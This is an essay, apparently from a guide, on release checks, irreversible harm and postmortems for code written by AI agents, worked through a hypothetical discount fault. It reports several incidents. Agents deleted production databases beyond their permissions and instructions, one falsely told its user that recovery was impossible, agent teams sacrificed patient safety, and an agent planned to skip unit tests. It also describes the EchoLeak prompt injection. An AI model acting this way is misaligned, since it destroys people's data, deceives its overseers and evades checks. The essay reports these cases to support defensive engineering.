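*AgentX* (2026) describes a version of this division at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Agents there propose changes to the recommendation system, write the code, manage its release and judge the results of comparisons with the old version. In three weeks, three such systems turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch. Each change also has to pass human review, and guardrail measures can block a release that otherwise looks successful. A shop could use its price check the same way, so that an agent couldn't keep the discount change live just because orders had risen.

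After a rollback, the fix is no longer urgent and can go through the usual checks. An emergency is harder to handle when rollback isn't possible. The agent that wrote the faulty code may have useful records of how the code works, and it can probably draft a repair quickly. But if the agent misread the task, it may repeat the mistake, as with the repair that stops negative prices but leaves the wrong addition in place.

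For the discount fault, a second agent should therefore write the emergency fix from the pricing policy and a few of the wrong orders, using the first agent's records only to find the relevant code. If only the original agent is available, someone else should at least supply the expected results. Either way, the fix should go first to a small share of traffic, even if only for a few minutes, and a person should approve it.

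Assigning more agents to the emergency won't necessarily make the repair safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. In one task, each had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

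The teams sacrificed more safety to save money than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap across their tests to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for harm, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

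Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, though the results were uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document stating what the whole system had to achieve, which the managing agent wrote before dividing up the work.

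The experiment used only Anthropic models, which built new software with conflicting goals rather than repairing a live fault. Still, work is divided in a similar way during an emergency repair. One agent might correct the checkout, another the stored orders and a third the refund page, and each could report success while customers still paid the wrong price. The shop should name one person or agent to lead the repair, and write down what must be true before the incident ends, such as "every new order with both discounts costs 72% of its list price". The lead should check this against live orders and be able to change any part of the repair, but not the alarm used to confirm whether it worked.

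## Harm that rollback cannot undo, and which changes need stronger checks first

When the shop restores its old discount code, new orders are priced correctly again, but 7,205 customers have already paid too little. Rollback changes what the software will do next without reversing its past effects on stored data, other companies' systems or people. Lonkar makes this distinction for agents that update themselves, and advises teams to identify irreversible actions before switching on a new version, then apply stricter controls to those actions.

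### What each kind of harm leaves behind

Teams usually restore deleted data from a backup, which lacks any changes made since it was taken. Suppose the shop copies its order database every midnight, and a faulty cleanup job empties the database at noon. Restoring the copy brings back everything except the orders placed since midnight, about 12,000 at 1,000 an hour. Customers have paid for those orders, so the shop has to rebuild them from card payments and confirmation emails. If the database also logs every change, the shop can restore it to any recent moment and lose only seconds or minutes of data. Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, offers this for production databases, with seven days of history on one of its plans, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

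A backup also has to be out of reach of whatever deleted the original. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on credentials whose theft would also destroy the means of recovery. Copies in several places may share one owner or one account. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, even though the fund had copies in more than one region. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company.

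Delayed deletion can make a backup unnecessary. The software hides the data immediately but permanently deletes it only after a waiting period, which must be longer than the detection latency. If a fault deleted orders and went unnoticed for 73 hours, as the discount fault did, a 48-hour waiting period would end 25 hours before anyone noticed.

Corrupted data is harder to restore because the backups may contain the corruption too. If the shop keeps 30 daily backups and notices a fault after 60 days, all 30 contain wrong values. It can calculate the correct ones only if it kept the inputs. For an order total, the shop needs the list price and both discounts. If the faulty code overwrote the list price in the order record, the shop has to find it somewhere else.

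A leaked secret, such as the shop's key to its payment provider, needs replacing at once. Deleting it from the log where it appeared isn't enough, because anyone who copied it can use it until the provider cancels it. Cancelling the key doesn't retrieve what an intruder has already taken. If an intruder downloads 1,000 customer records a minute and the provider cancels the key after 20 minutes, the intruder has 20,000 records. Customers can change their passwords but not their dates of birth, so the shop can do little more than warn them and watch for fraud.

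The nearest remedy for money sent by mistake is a compensating transaction, which offsets the earlier one. If a faulty refund page pays 500 customers an extra $40 each, the shop can ask for the $20,000 back. If customers return 70% of it, the shop is still $6,000 short. For the discount fault, a compensating transaction isn't worth attempting, because the staff time and lost goodwill would outweigh the $2 collected from each of the 7,205 customers.

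Compensation can also go wrong. If the repair program crashes halfway and restarts, it may charge some customers twice. Jarmak describes a safeguard in which the program records each action under a unique identifier before taking it. After a crash, the program retries under the same identifier, so the payment service can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result.

Nobody can take back a message that someone has read. If the shop wrongly tells 200,000 customers that it has cancelled their orders, it can send a correction, but some of them will already have bought elsewhere. The shop could instead send the first 500 messages and wait half an hour. If one recipient in 50 complains in that time, the shop will have about ten complaints before it sends the other 199,500 messages.

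If an update leaves a device unable to start, the team can't send it a fix. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. At ten minutes each, 10,000 such repairs take almost 1,700 hours. A device can recover from a failed start by switching back to a second, working copy of its software. It should also switch back if it starts but can't reach the network, because it can't download a fix. Neither measure recovers the time users lose while the device is down.

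Wrong records spread when other systems copy them. The shop's order totals may go to its accounting software, its tax return and a loyalty scheme that awards points for money spent. Fixing the order database doesn't fix those copies, so the shop has to send each system a correcting entry and compare the records until they match. These corrections don't undo decisions people made from the wrong figures, such as cutting next month's marketing budget.

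### Two databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted companies' production databases while working on other tasks. The agents did this directly, not through faults in released code, so there was no canary to stop or release to roll back. These incidents show how quickly lasting harm can happen and how much the outcome depends on which copies of the data survive.

The first deletion happened to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, while he was building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing code, and eleven of his warnings were in capital letters. He hadn't realised that development and production shared a single database.

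The agent then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin got the data back, though accounts differ on how. LatestLY reproduces a post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. A team should therefore rely on a recovery procedure it has tested, not on advice from the agent that caused the damage.

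Replit's rollback discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including changes to the database, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. A team that restores an old checkpoint may therefore lose valid records that customers have added since. Replit responded to the incident by separating development databases from production ones and adding a planning-only mode for the agent.

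The second deletion hit PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the Cursor coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

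A single request took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups on the same volume. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would be fast for most incidents, but the deletion had already finished. A monitor that runs every five minutes would also have been too late.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Stripe, PocketOS's payment service, was also still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

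Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the missing three months of data could be recovered. Railway's Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. The recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms, and PocketOS presumably had to combine the recovered data with bookings made in the meantime.

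Crane says that every Railway token had full authority, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent's token gave it far more authority than its task required. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands, but as Jarmak points out, a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

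Before PocketOS lost its database, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours if a person made them through its website, but not if they came through its API, the interface that other programs use. Eleven days before the loss, another customer asked for help with a deleted volume in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups. Agents often use interfaces built for programs, so a team should check that its safeguards cover those interfaces as well as the screens that people see.

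A delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion in time, so some deletions also need approval. Prisma, which makes database tools, recommends that agents never delete data without a person's explicit confirmation, except in a temporary database created for the current task. Crane adds that the agent shouldn't be able to complete the confirmation itself, and suggests sending it by text message or email.

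### Whether to check more or correct faster

People who build software with agents disagree about how much checking should come before release. OpenAI's Lopopolo favors light checks, arguing that when agents produce work much faster than people can examine it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo reports that a small team merged about 1,500 agent-written pull requests in five months, with very few checks that could block a merge. If a test failed erratically, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change.

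The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor code, until it gave most of that work to agents too. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so many of the people affected by a fault could report it to colleagues.

Lopopolo adds that such light checks would be irresponsible for a team with low output. But high output only means that waiting delays more work. It doesn't make any harm easier to reverse. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and one fault in 100 does permanent harm. A team that releases 50 changes a week will cause permanent harm about once a year, and one that releases 200 will do so about once every three months.

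Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, makes a similar case on behalf of Rootly, which sells incident-management software. While Rootly was switching feature-flag systems, an agent changed the wrong flag in the wrong system. The code was correct and the tests passed, so Rousseau believes no code review would have caught the mistake. Rootly now prefers to invest in anomaly detection, staged releases and automatic rollback rather than faster review, though Rousseau concedes, "I won't claim it works yet."

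Rousseau's example supports only part of this argument. The wrong flag was easy to reverse, but it broke a feature in staging for hours before anyone noticed. In production, it would have affected users for just as long unless Rootly's monitoring was better than its staging checks. Restoring earlier code would not have repaired the PocketOS deletion or the extraction of 46.5 million chat messages from a McKinsey system, both of which are on Rousseau's list of recent agent failures.

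Rousseau's best evidence comes from the software company Intercom, where agents drive 93% of pull requests. Downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. However, only 19% of pull requests went through without a human reviewer, so the results don't show what happens when a company gives up most human review. Downtime also doesn't measure silent failures or leaked data.

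Russinovich and Hanselman, both senior engineers at Microsoft, put more weight on expert judgment in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article in *Communications of the ACM* as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. They mainly propose that companies keep hiring junior developers and pair them with experienced mentors. They also argue that some bugs, design flaws and vulnerabilities will get through unless skilled engineers look for them, but they don't propose a rule for releases.

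Russinovich and Hanselman give the example of a program that was crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several tasks finishes first. An agent added a short pause to the code. They say that such a change only masks the fault, and that a junior developer might accept it if the crash stopped appearing in tests.

Fast rollback works poorly for a fault like this. Suppose a pause reduces a crash from one request in 100 to one in 100,000. A small canary would quickly find the common crash but would probably miss the rare one. If the crash happens after a customer's payment goes through but before the shop saves the order, rollback can't repair the harm. An expert who understood the cause could reject the change before it was deployed. But Russinovich and Hanselman give examples rather than detection rates, and even an expert may miss a race condition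 with only four minutes to review each change.

Neither code review nor rollback would have helped with the database deletions, because there was no pull request to review and no earlier code worth restoring. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. A team that lets agents act on live systems therefore needs limits on those actions, whatever it decides about code review.

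### Choosing a release rule

Much of the disagreement disappears if the team considers the worst plausible fault in each code change and asks whether they could reverse the harm, and whether monitoring would reveal the fault before the harm became serious. Detecting a slow web page within an hour might be soon enough, but a mass deletion may do serious harm in less than a second.

| | Monitoring would reveal a fault quickly | A fault could stay hidden |
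|---|---|---|
| The team can reverse the harm | Example: a new layout for the product page. Rule: run automatic tests and a canary, with automatic rollback. Human review is optional. | Example: an internal sales report calculated from stored orders. Rule: compare the results with a separate calculation, and keep the old version until several reports agree. |
| Some of the harm is permanent | Example: a new program that emails every customer. Rule: a person approves the release, and the program sends a small batch first, then waits for complaints. | Example: a new way of calculating refunds. Rule: an expert reviews the code against a written policy. The new code then runs on copies of real requests without paying anyone, before a canary with a spending limit. |

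Light checks make sense for changes like the product page, and OpenAI's internal beta probably had many of those. The pause that masks a race condition needs the same checks as the refund calculation if the code handles payments. Code designed to evade monitoring needs the strictest rule whatever it appears to do, because a team can't rely on runtime signals to reveal it.

Better engineering can justify lighter checks before release. The discount change initially needs the same checks as the refund calculation, because the shop won't recover the lost money and the usual monitoring signals barely change. Once the price check is running, a wrongly priced order triggers an alarm within minutes, and a small canary release limits the loss to a few dollars. Delayed deletion also justifies lighter checks for a cleanup job, because the harm can be reversed for 48 hours.

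The team should choose which rules apply to a change before it has any test results. Lonkar recommends this for agents' updates to themselves, so that a good score can't become a reason to relax the controls. The agent that wrote the change shouldn't choose the rules. An automatic check can assign the stricter rules to any change that deletes data, moves money, sends messages, handles keys or updates devices, and only a named person should be able to override it. If a pull request changes both a page layout and a refund calculation, the whole pull request should follow the rules for refunds.

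A rough calculation shows when expert review is worth its cost. Suppose a review costs $100 in time and delay, 4% of changes are faulty, and review catches half of the faults. One review in 50 then prevents a fault, so preventing each fault costs $5,000. That is too much for a page layout fault that would leave only $50 of harm after a quick rollback, but it is less than the $6,000 the shop lost to the faulty refund page. If a single fault could close the company, for example by destroying its only customer records, the team should require review even when the average saving is lower than the cost.

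### What a risk model misses

Amazon's Prime Video normally blocks all releases during major live events, such as American football games, because a fault could interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. The block also delays the roughly 95% of changes that would have caused no incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify the risky changes so that the others could be released.

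Kurup and colleagues used Prime Video's incident reports to find 149 commits that had caused incidents, and added 2,831 others to match the real incident rate of about 5%. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, measured features of each change, such as how many functions it contained and how deeply its conditions were nested. Static-analysis tools counted breaches of coding style. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then estimated the risk from these features. The researchers also tested the method on 22,300 changes from open-source Apache projects.

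Recall is the share of risky changes that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged changes that are actually risky. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across the two datasets, the model averaged 0.83 recall and a 0.81 F1 score. On Prime Video's changes, its recall was 0.788 and its precision was 0.926.

At Prime Video's rates, 50 of every 1,000 changes cause an incident. The model would flag about 42 of the 1,000, 39 of them risky, and clear the other 958, including 11 that cause incidents. Releasing only the cleared changes would cut the incident rate from 5% to about 1.1%, but a complete freeze would hold back those 11 as well. A team with the same rates and 200 changes a week would release about two cleared changes a week that cause incidents.

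The number of misses doesn't measure how much harm they do, because the model predicts only whether a change will cause an incident, not how serious the incident will be or whether anyone can reverse it. A team might reasonably accept two broken page layouts a week to release nearly everything else on time, but not two changes that send payments to the wrong accounts.

The model may also miss silent failures more often than its recall suggests. Kurup and colleagues counted a change as risky only if an incident report identified it as the cause. A change that undercharged customers but never led to a report would count as safe in both the training data and the test results.

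The model can also miss a harmful edit that looks simple. Code structure was the strongest predictor of risk, with an F1 score of 0.809 when the model used nothing else, while the size of the change was much weaker, at 0.565. Neither measure would show that the one-line discount change breaks the shop's pricing policy.

The recall figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 85%, because it is based on only 149 risky changes. The researchers mixed changes from different dates in the training and test data, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. It wouldn't have that advantage in live use. Prime Video's live trial was still only planned. Kurup and colleagues expect the method to work on AI-generated code but don't report separate results for it.

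Asking a language model to judge the risk directly worked less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, found nearly as many of Prime Video's risky changes (recall 0.779), but its precision was only 0.157, so about five of every six changes it flagged were safe. To find the same 39 risky changes among 1,000, reviewers would have had to check about 250 instead of 42. That model is now over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

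Prime Video intends its model to send changes to a person for review, not to approve or block them on its own. A team that uses such a risk score should let it add checks but never remove them. An expert would then review a new refund calculation even if its score were near zero, and a page layout change with a high score would get an extra reviewer.

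## Blameless postmortems when an agent wrote the code

Even after the undercharging stops, a similar fault could follow until the shop understands how a wrong price passed every check. Reliability engineers investigate this in a blameless postmortem. Google recommends deciding in advance which events need one. Its common triggers include any data loss, a rollback, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand. The discount fault qualifies because the finance team, rather than an alarm, found it.

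### Why a culprit ends the inquiry early

Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, which John Allspaw first published on Etsy's engineering blog in 2012, describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes the engineer closest to a failure. Engineers stop giving details about their mistakes, so managers know less about how people really do the work. The conditions for the next failure then stay hidden, and when it happens, it brings more punishment.

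Allspaw wants engineers to be able to explain without fear what they did, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. The assumptions matter most, because an action that looks careless afterwards made sense to the person at the time. Google similarly assumes in its postmortems that everyone had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. Allspaw still holds the engineers responsible for helping to design the remedies, since they know the most about the error.

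Google says its experience shows that a blameless culture makes systems more reliable. A comparison with teams that punish mistakes would be stronger evidence, but even without one, it is plausible that people who fear punishment stay silent about mistakes.

Even without the threat of punishment, people stop looking for causes once somebody accepts the blame. Etsy (2016) describes a meeting about a nine-minute outage at which an engineer apologised for not paying attention. The group was ready to record "engineer error" and go back to work, but the facilitator asked the engineer to go through each step before the release, including the page of test results. Most people in the room thought the page showed zero failed tests, but it showed eight, in a small italic font that put slashes through its zeros. Telling one engineer to be more careful would have left the page misleading for everyone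 else.

### What changes when the author is an agent

An agent has no job to lose, and a log can record most of what it did, but the people involved know things that no log contains. At the shop, someone wrote a one-line task without the pricing policy, someone approved the change after a glance, and someone set up the agent so that it wrote the only test of its own price. A reviewer who expects a reprimand may claim to have read the code closely, and then the shop won't learn that its reviewers have under four minutes for each change.

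Blaming the AI can end an investigation as early as blaming human error does, and it may even meet less resistance because it blames no one in the room. tianpan.co's *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy* (2026) compares rewording a prompt and closing the incident to blaming the last developer who touched a file. In its example, the same kind of failure returns two weeks later in a different feature with a different prompt.

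Hospitals have had the same problem with staff mistakes. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* doesn't accept human error as a root cause. If a well-trained person makes a mistake in ordinary working conditions, a colleague could make it too, and retraining the first person won't prevent that.

The comparison between agents and people has limits. Google's guide says you can't fix people, only the systems around them, but a team can change an agent's instructions or model for every later task at once. The team also shouldn't assume that the agent acted in good faith. It should check whether the agent weakened a test or worked around a restriction, since that would call for tighter limits rather than a clearer task. Google's assumption of good faith is still useful because it prompts the team to ask what information the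 agent had, which a complete log can show exactly.

Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. The shop's reviewer could reject the change but had neither the time nor the policy needed to find the fault. Whoever sets the number of reviews per day, or decides what a task must contain, has more control over whether a similar fault gets through again.

### Preserving the evidence

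*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident investigation and sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how people trained and configured the agent, including its standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

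The discount fault has causes of all three kinds. The agent misunderstood "combine", the task didn't include the pricing policy, and the setup let the agent write the only test of its own work. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the result of the other factors. Investigators who conclude only that the agent misunderstood the task have therefore found just the most visible cause.

Without logs, investigators may not get even that far. A flaw called EchoLeak let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request or had identified them and complied anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes.

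The table lists the evidence to save before anyone changes the system further.

| Evidence | Use in the discount postmortem |
|---|---|
| Task and standing instructions | Show that the agent never received the pricing policy |
| Exact model version and settings | Allow the team to rerun the task |
| Files and search results, as the model received them | Show whether the agent came across the policy anyway |
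| Tool calls, with results, errors and permissions | Show whether the agent changed existing tests |
| Reasoning written during the run | May show whether the agent considered multiplying |
| Test results, with the version of each test | Show that the expected price of $70 came from the same session |
| Approvals, with times and the information on screen | Show what the reviewer could have noticed |
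| Release log and order records | Show when the harm began and whom it affected |

The log should contain both what the model received and what each tool produced, because the scaffolding may pass on only part of a tool's output. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. Anyone who later read the full output would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them.

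Logs can be deleted before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Thirty days would be enough for the fault that the finance team noticed after three days, but not for one like Microsoft's, which lay dormant from July to November. A team should keep its own copy for at least as long as the code is in production. At one megabyte per change, 200 changes a week take up about 10 GB a year. The logs may contain customers' data, so the team should restrict access to the full logs and include only a redacted version in the postmortem.

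### Building the timeline and rerunning the task

The hospital guide tells investigators to draw a timeline, compare it with what should have happened, and ask why each difference arose. It recommends a team of four to six people that starts within 72 hours and finishes within 30 to 45 days. A shop investigating a wrong price could use fewer people and finish in a week. People involved in the event give interviews but don't join the team, because they may steer the investigation away from their own part or, out of guilt, demand excessive remedies.

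The agent that wrote the code shouldn't write the postmortem, though another model can help search the logs. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic and rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but weak at separating causation from correlation. People should therefore make the final judgment about causes, as Jarmak also recommends.

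Unlike hospital investigators, software investigators can repeat the event. A model may write different code each time it receives the same task, so a single run reveals little about how often the fault occurs. The team should restore the codebase to its earlier state, use the same model version, instructions and settings, and give the agent no access to production. It must also hide the later fix and any notes about the incident, or the agent could read the answer. The team should check each result against the pricing formula, since the agent may write another faulty test.

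Suppose the shop reruns the discount task 20 times and the agent adds the percentages in 14 of them. The original run doesn't count towards the total, because the shop chose it for being faulty. The estimated fault rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%.

The shop then changes one thing at a time:

- With the pricing policy added to the task, none of 20 runs contains the fault. The missing policy was clearly a major cause, although the remaining fault rate could still be as high as 14%.
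- With a different model and the original task, 12 of 20 runs contain the fault. That is too close to 14 to show that the second model is any better, so switching models would be a poor remedy.

With a fault rate of 70%, a single rerun had a 30% chance of producing the right price, which might have led the team to dismiss the original fault as a fluke. Rarer faults take more runs to reproduce. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing at all in 20 runs (0.95²⁰). Rewording the task is unlikely to help much with a fault that rare, so the team should concentrate on the checks that ought to catch it.

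For a long task, the team can use a replay method that Jarmak covers, in which they keep the original run up to a chosen step, change one input there and let the agent continue. This costs less than starting again and can show where the mistake began. Both methods need the original model, so the team should do the reruns before the provider retires it.

### Checking the agent's explanation

An agent's explanation of why it added the percentages is weaker evidence than the Etsy engineer's apology, because the model writes it afterwards from whatever text it then has. In a new session, that may be only the code and the question, from which the model can construct a plausible reason. The explanation can also end an inquiry in the same way as the apology if people take it as a confession. The founder of PocketOS, for example, wrote that the agent which deleted the company's database had "confessed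 in writing".

Reasoning that the agent wrote during the run is more useful. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. But they warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced an action, and that penalising models for reasoning about cheating during training can lead them to hide it.

The team should divide the agent's explanation into claims and check each one. If the agent says it consulted the pricing policy, the policy should be among the files it opened. If it says the existing tests passed, the log should contain that test run and its result.

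Claims about why an agent wrote faulty code need to be tested with an experiment. Suppose the agent says it added the percentages because the existing function was called `add_discount`. The shop can rename the function and rerun the task. If 13 of 20 runs still contain the fault, compared with 14 under the old name, the name probably made little difference.

### Two disputes over causes at Amazon

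The cause a company names for an incident affects what it fixes. Amazon has publicly disputed the causes the *Financial Times* reported for two sets of incidents.

In the earlier case, from mid-December 2025, AWS engineers reportedly let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make certain changes. According to the newspaper's account, relayed by The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter.

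Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but according to Amazon's statement in Engadget, the employee had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving AI tools, which Amazon says never happened.

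Both accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption could be largely true. Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account is consistent with a misconfigured role. Narrower permissions would have stopped Kiro from deleting anything important, and the excess permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had made a more cautious choice. Amazon argues that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual action, which is true of the permissions, but a person might have been much less likely to delete the whole environment.

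Amazon says it added numerous safeguards and names one, mandatory peer review for production access. That requirement covers people as well as AI tools, which follows from Amazon's view of the cause. If Amazon had blamed Kiro alone, it might have restricted only that tool and left the same permissions available to the next tool.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's retail website, which had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their account information or product prices for six hours. Ars Technica's 2026 article *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* carries the *Financial Times* report of an internal briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According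 to the *Financial Times*, someone deleted that reference before engineers met to discuss the outages.

Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts may conflict partly because they define AI involvement differently and cover different periods. A change based on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if a person writes every line. The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers incidents from about a week. Outsiders can't settle the rest without the incident records. Amazon has an interest in defending the AI tools it promotes, and the newspaper's main evidence is a document that readers can't examine in full.

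The two sides also disagree about the remedy. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for releases to the most critical parts of the retail site.

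Even if Amazon's account of the wiki incident is completely accurate, it contains several possible causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Possible remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer trusted bad advice | New guidance or training | Another engineer trusts similar advice |
| The AI tool gave bad advice | Senior review of AI-assisted changes | Someone reads the outdated page directly and makes the same mistake |
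| The wiki was out of date | An owner and an expiry date for every page | A mistake from another source spreads just as far |
| One mistake could affect too much of the site | Staged releases and limits on each change | Mistakes continue, but each reaches fewer customers |

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* attributes the incident to the limits of language models and mainly recommends more human oversight. A better model might not have helped, because even an accurate summary of an outdated page is outdated. Amazon stresses the cause in the last row, saying that its systems let one error have "broader impact than it should have". Yet the only specific remedy in its statement is updated guidance, which belongs in the first row. Amazon also says it has addressed the issue but doesn't explain how, so it may have done more. Limiting the impact of any one change deserves priority because it also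 reduces the harm from mistakes nobody predicted.

Public databases can't resolve such disputes. The AI Incident Database records both accounts of the Kiro interruption in *Incident 1442*, but Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases depend on public reports and don't include activity logs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes required fields for how an agent failed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage and warns that collecting incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk.

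### A postmortem of the discount fault

The shop has complete records, so it can give more precise figures. It undercharged customers by a total of $14,810 on 7,405 orders in the 75 hours from the start of the canary, including the two hours it took to respond.

| Time | What happened | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A person gave the agent a one-line task | The task form didn't ask for the relevant policy |
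| Before release | The agent added the percentages and wrote a test that expected $70 | No rule required an independent source for expected prices |
| Before release | A second model reviewed the change | It received the same one-line task |
| Before release | A person approved the change | The reviewer had under four minutes and saw only that the tests had passed |
| Hour 0 | The canary began | Its signals could not distinguish a wrong discount from a new one |
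| Hour 1 | Full release began | No live check compared prices with the policy |
| Hour 73 | The finance team noticed the undercharging | No earlier check compared discounts with the budget |
| Hour 75 | The correction took effect | Tracing took an hour, and deciding and correcting took another |

The table uses roles instead of names because anyone in those roles could have made the same decisions. The general weakness is that every check before release relied on the same incomplete task, and nothing compared the result with the policy afterward.

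The shop should next look for the same weakness in other changes. Suppose its provenance records list 600 changes the agent made under the same instructions in the past three weeks, 30 of which affect prices, refunds or tax. Comparing those 30 with the relevant policies would take seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The shop might find a loyalty page that also adds two discounts together, and a refund test whose expected value came from the refund code itself. A text search for added percentages would find only the loyalty page. The shop should search human-written code as well, since the agent may have copied the pattern from there.

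Before publishing the postmortem, the shop could do as Google does and ask senior engineers whether the draft examines the causes deeply enough and whether its action plan is appropriate. Google then shares the result as widely as it can, so that other teams can look for the same conditions in their own systems.

### Ranking the corrective actions

Hospitals rank corrective actions by how little they rely on people to remember what to do. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), a patient slid off a chair in the shower. Retraining the nurses is a weaker action, providing extra staff for patients at risk is an intermediate one, and requiring a chair with secure straps is a stronger one. Teams using coding agents can rank corrective actions the same way, by how little they rely on a model to follow an instruction or on a reviewer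 to notice a mistake.

The shop's actions appear below from weakest to strongest, each with one owner and a deadline.

| Action | Strength | Reason | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a line to the agent's instructions: "Apply vouchers to the price left after the member discount" | Weaker | Works only if the agent follows it | Engineer who maintains the instructions, today |
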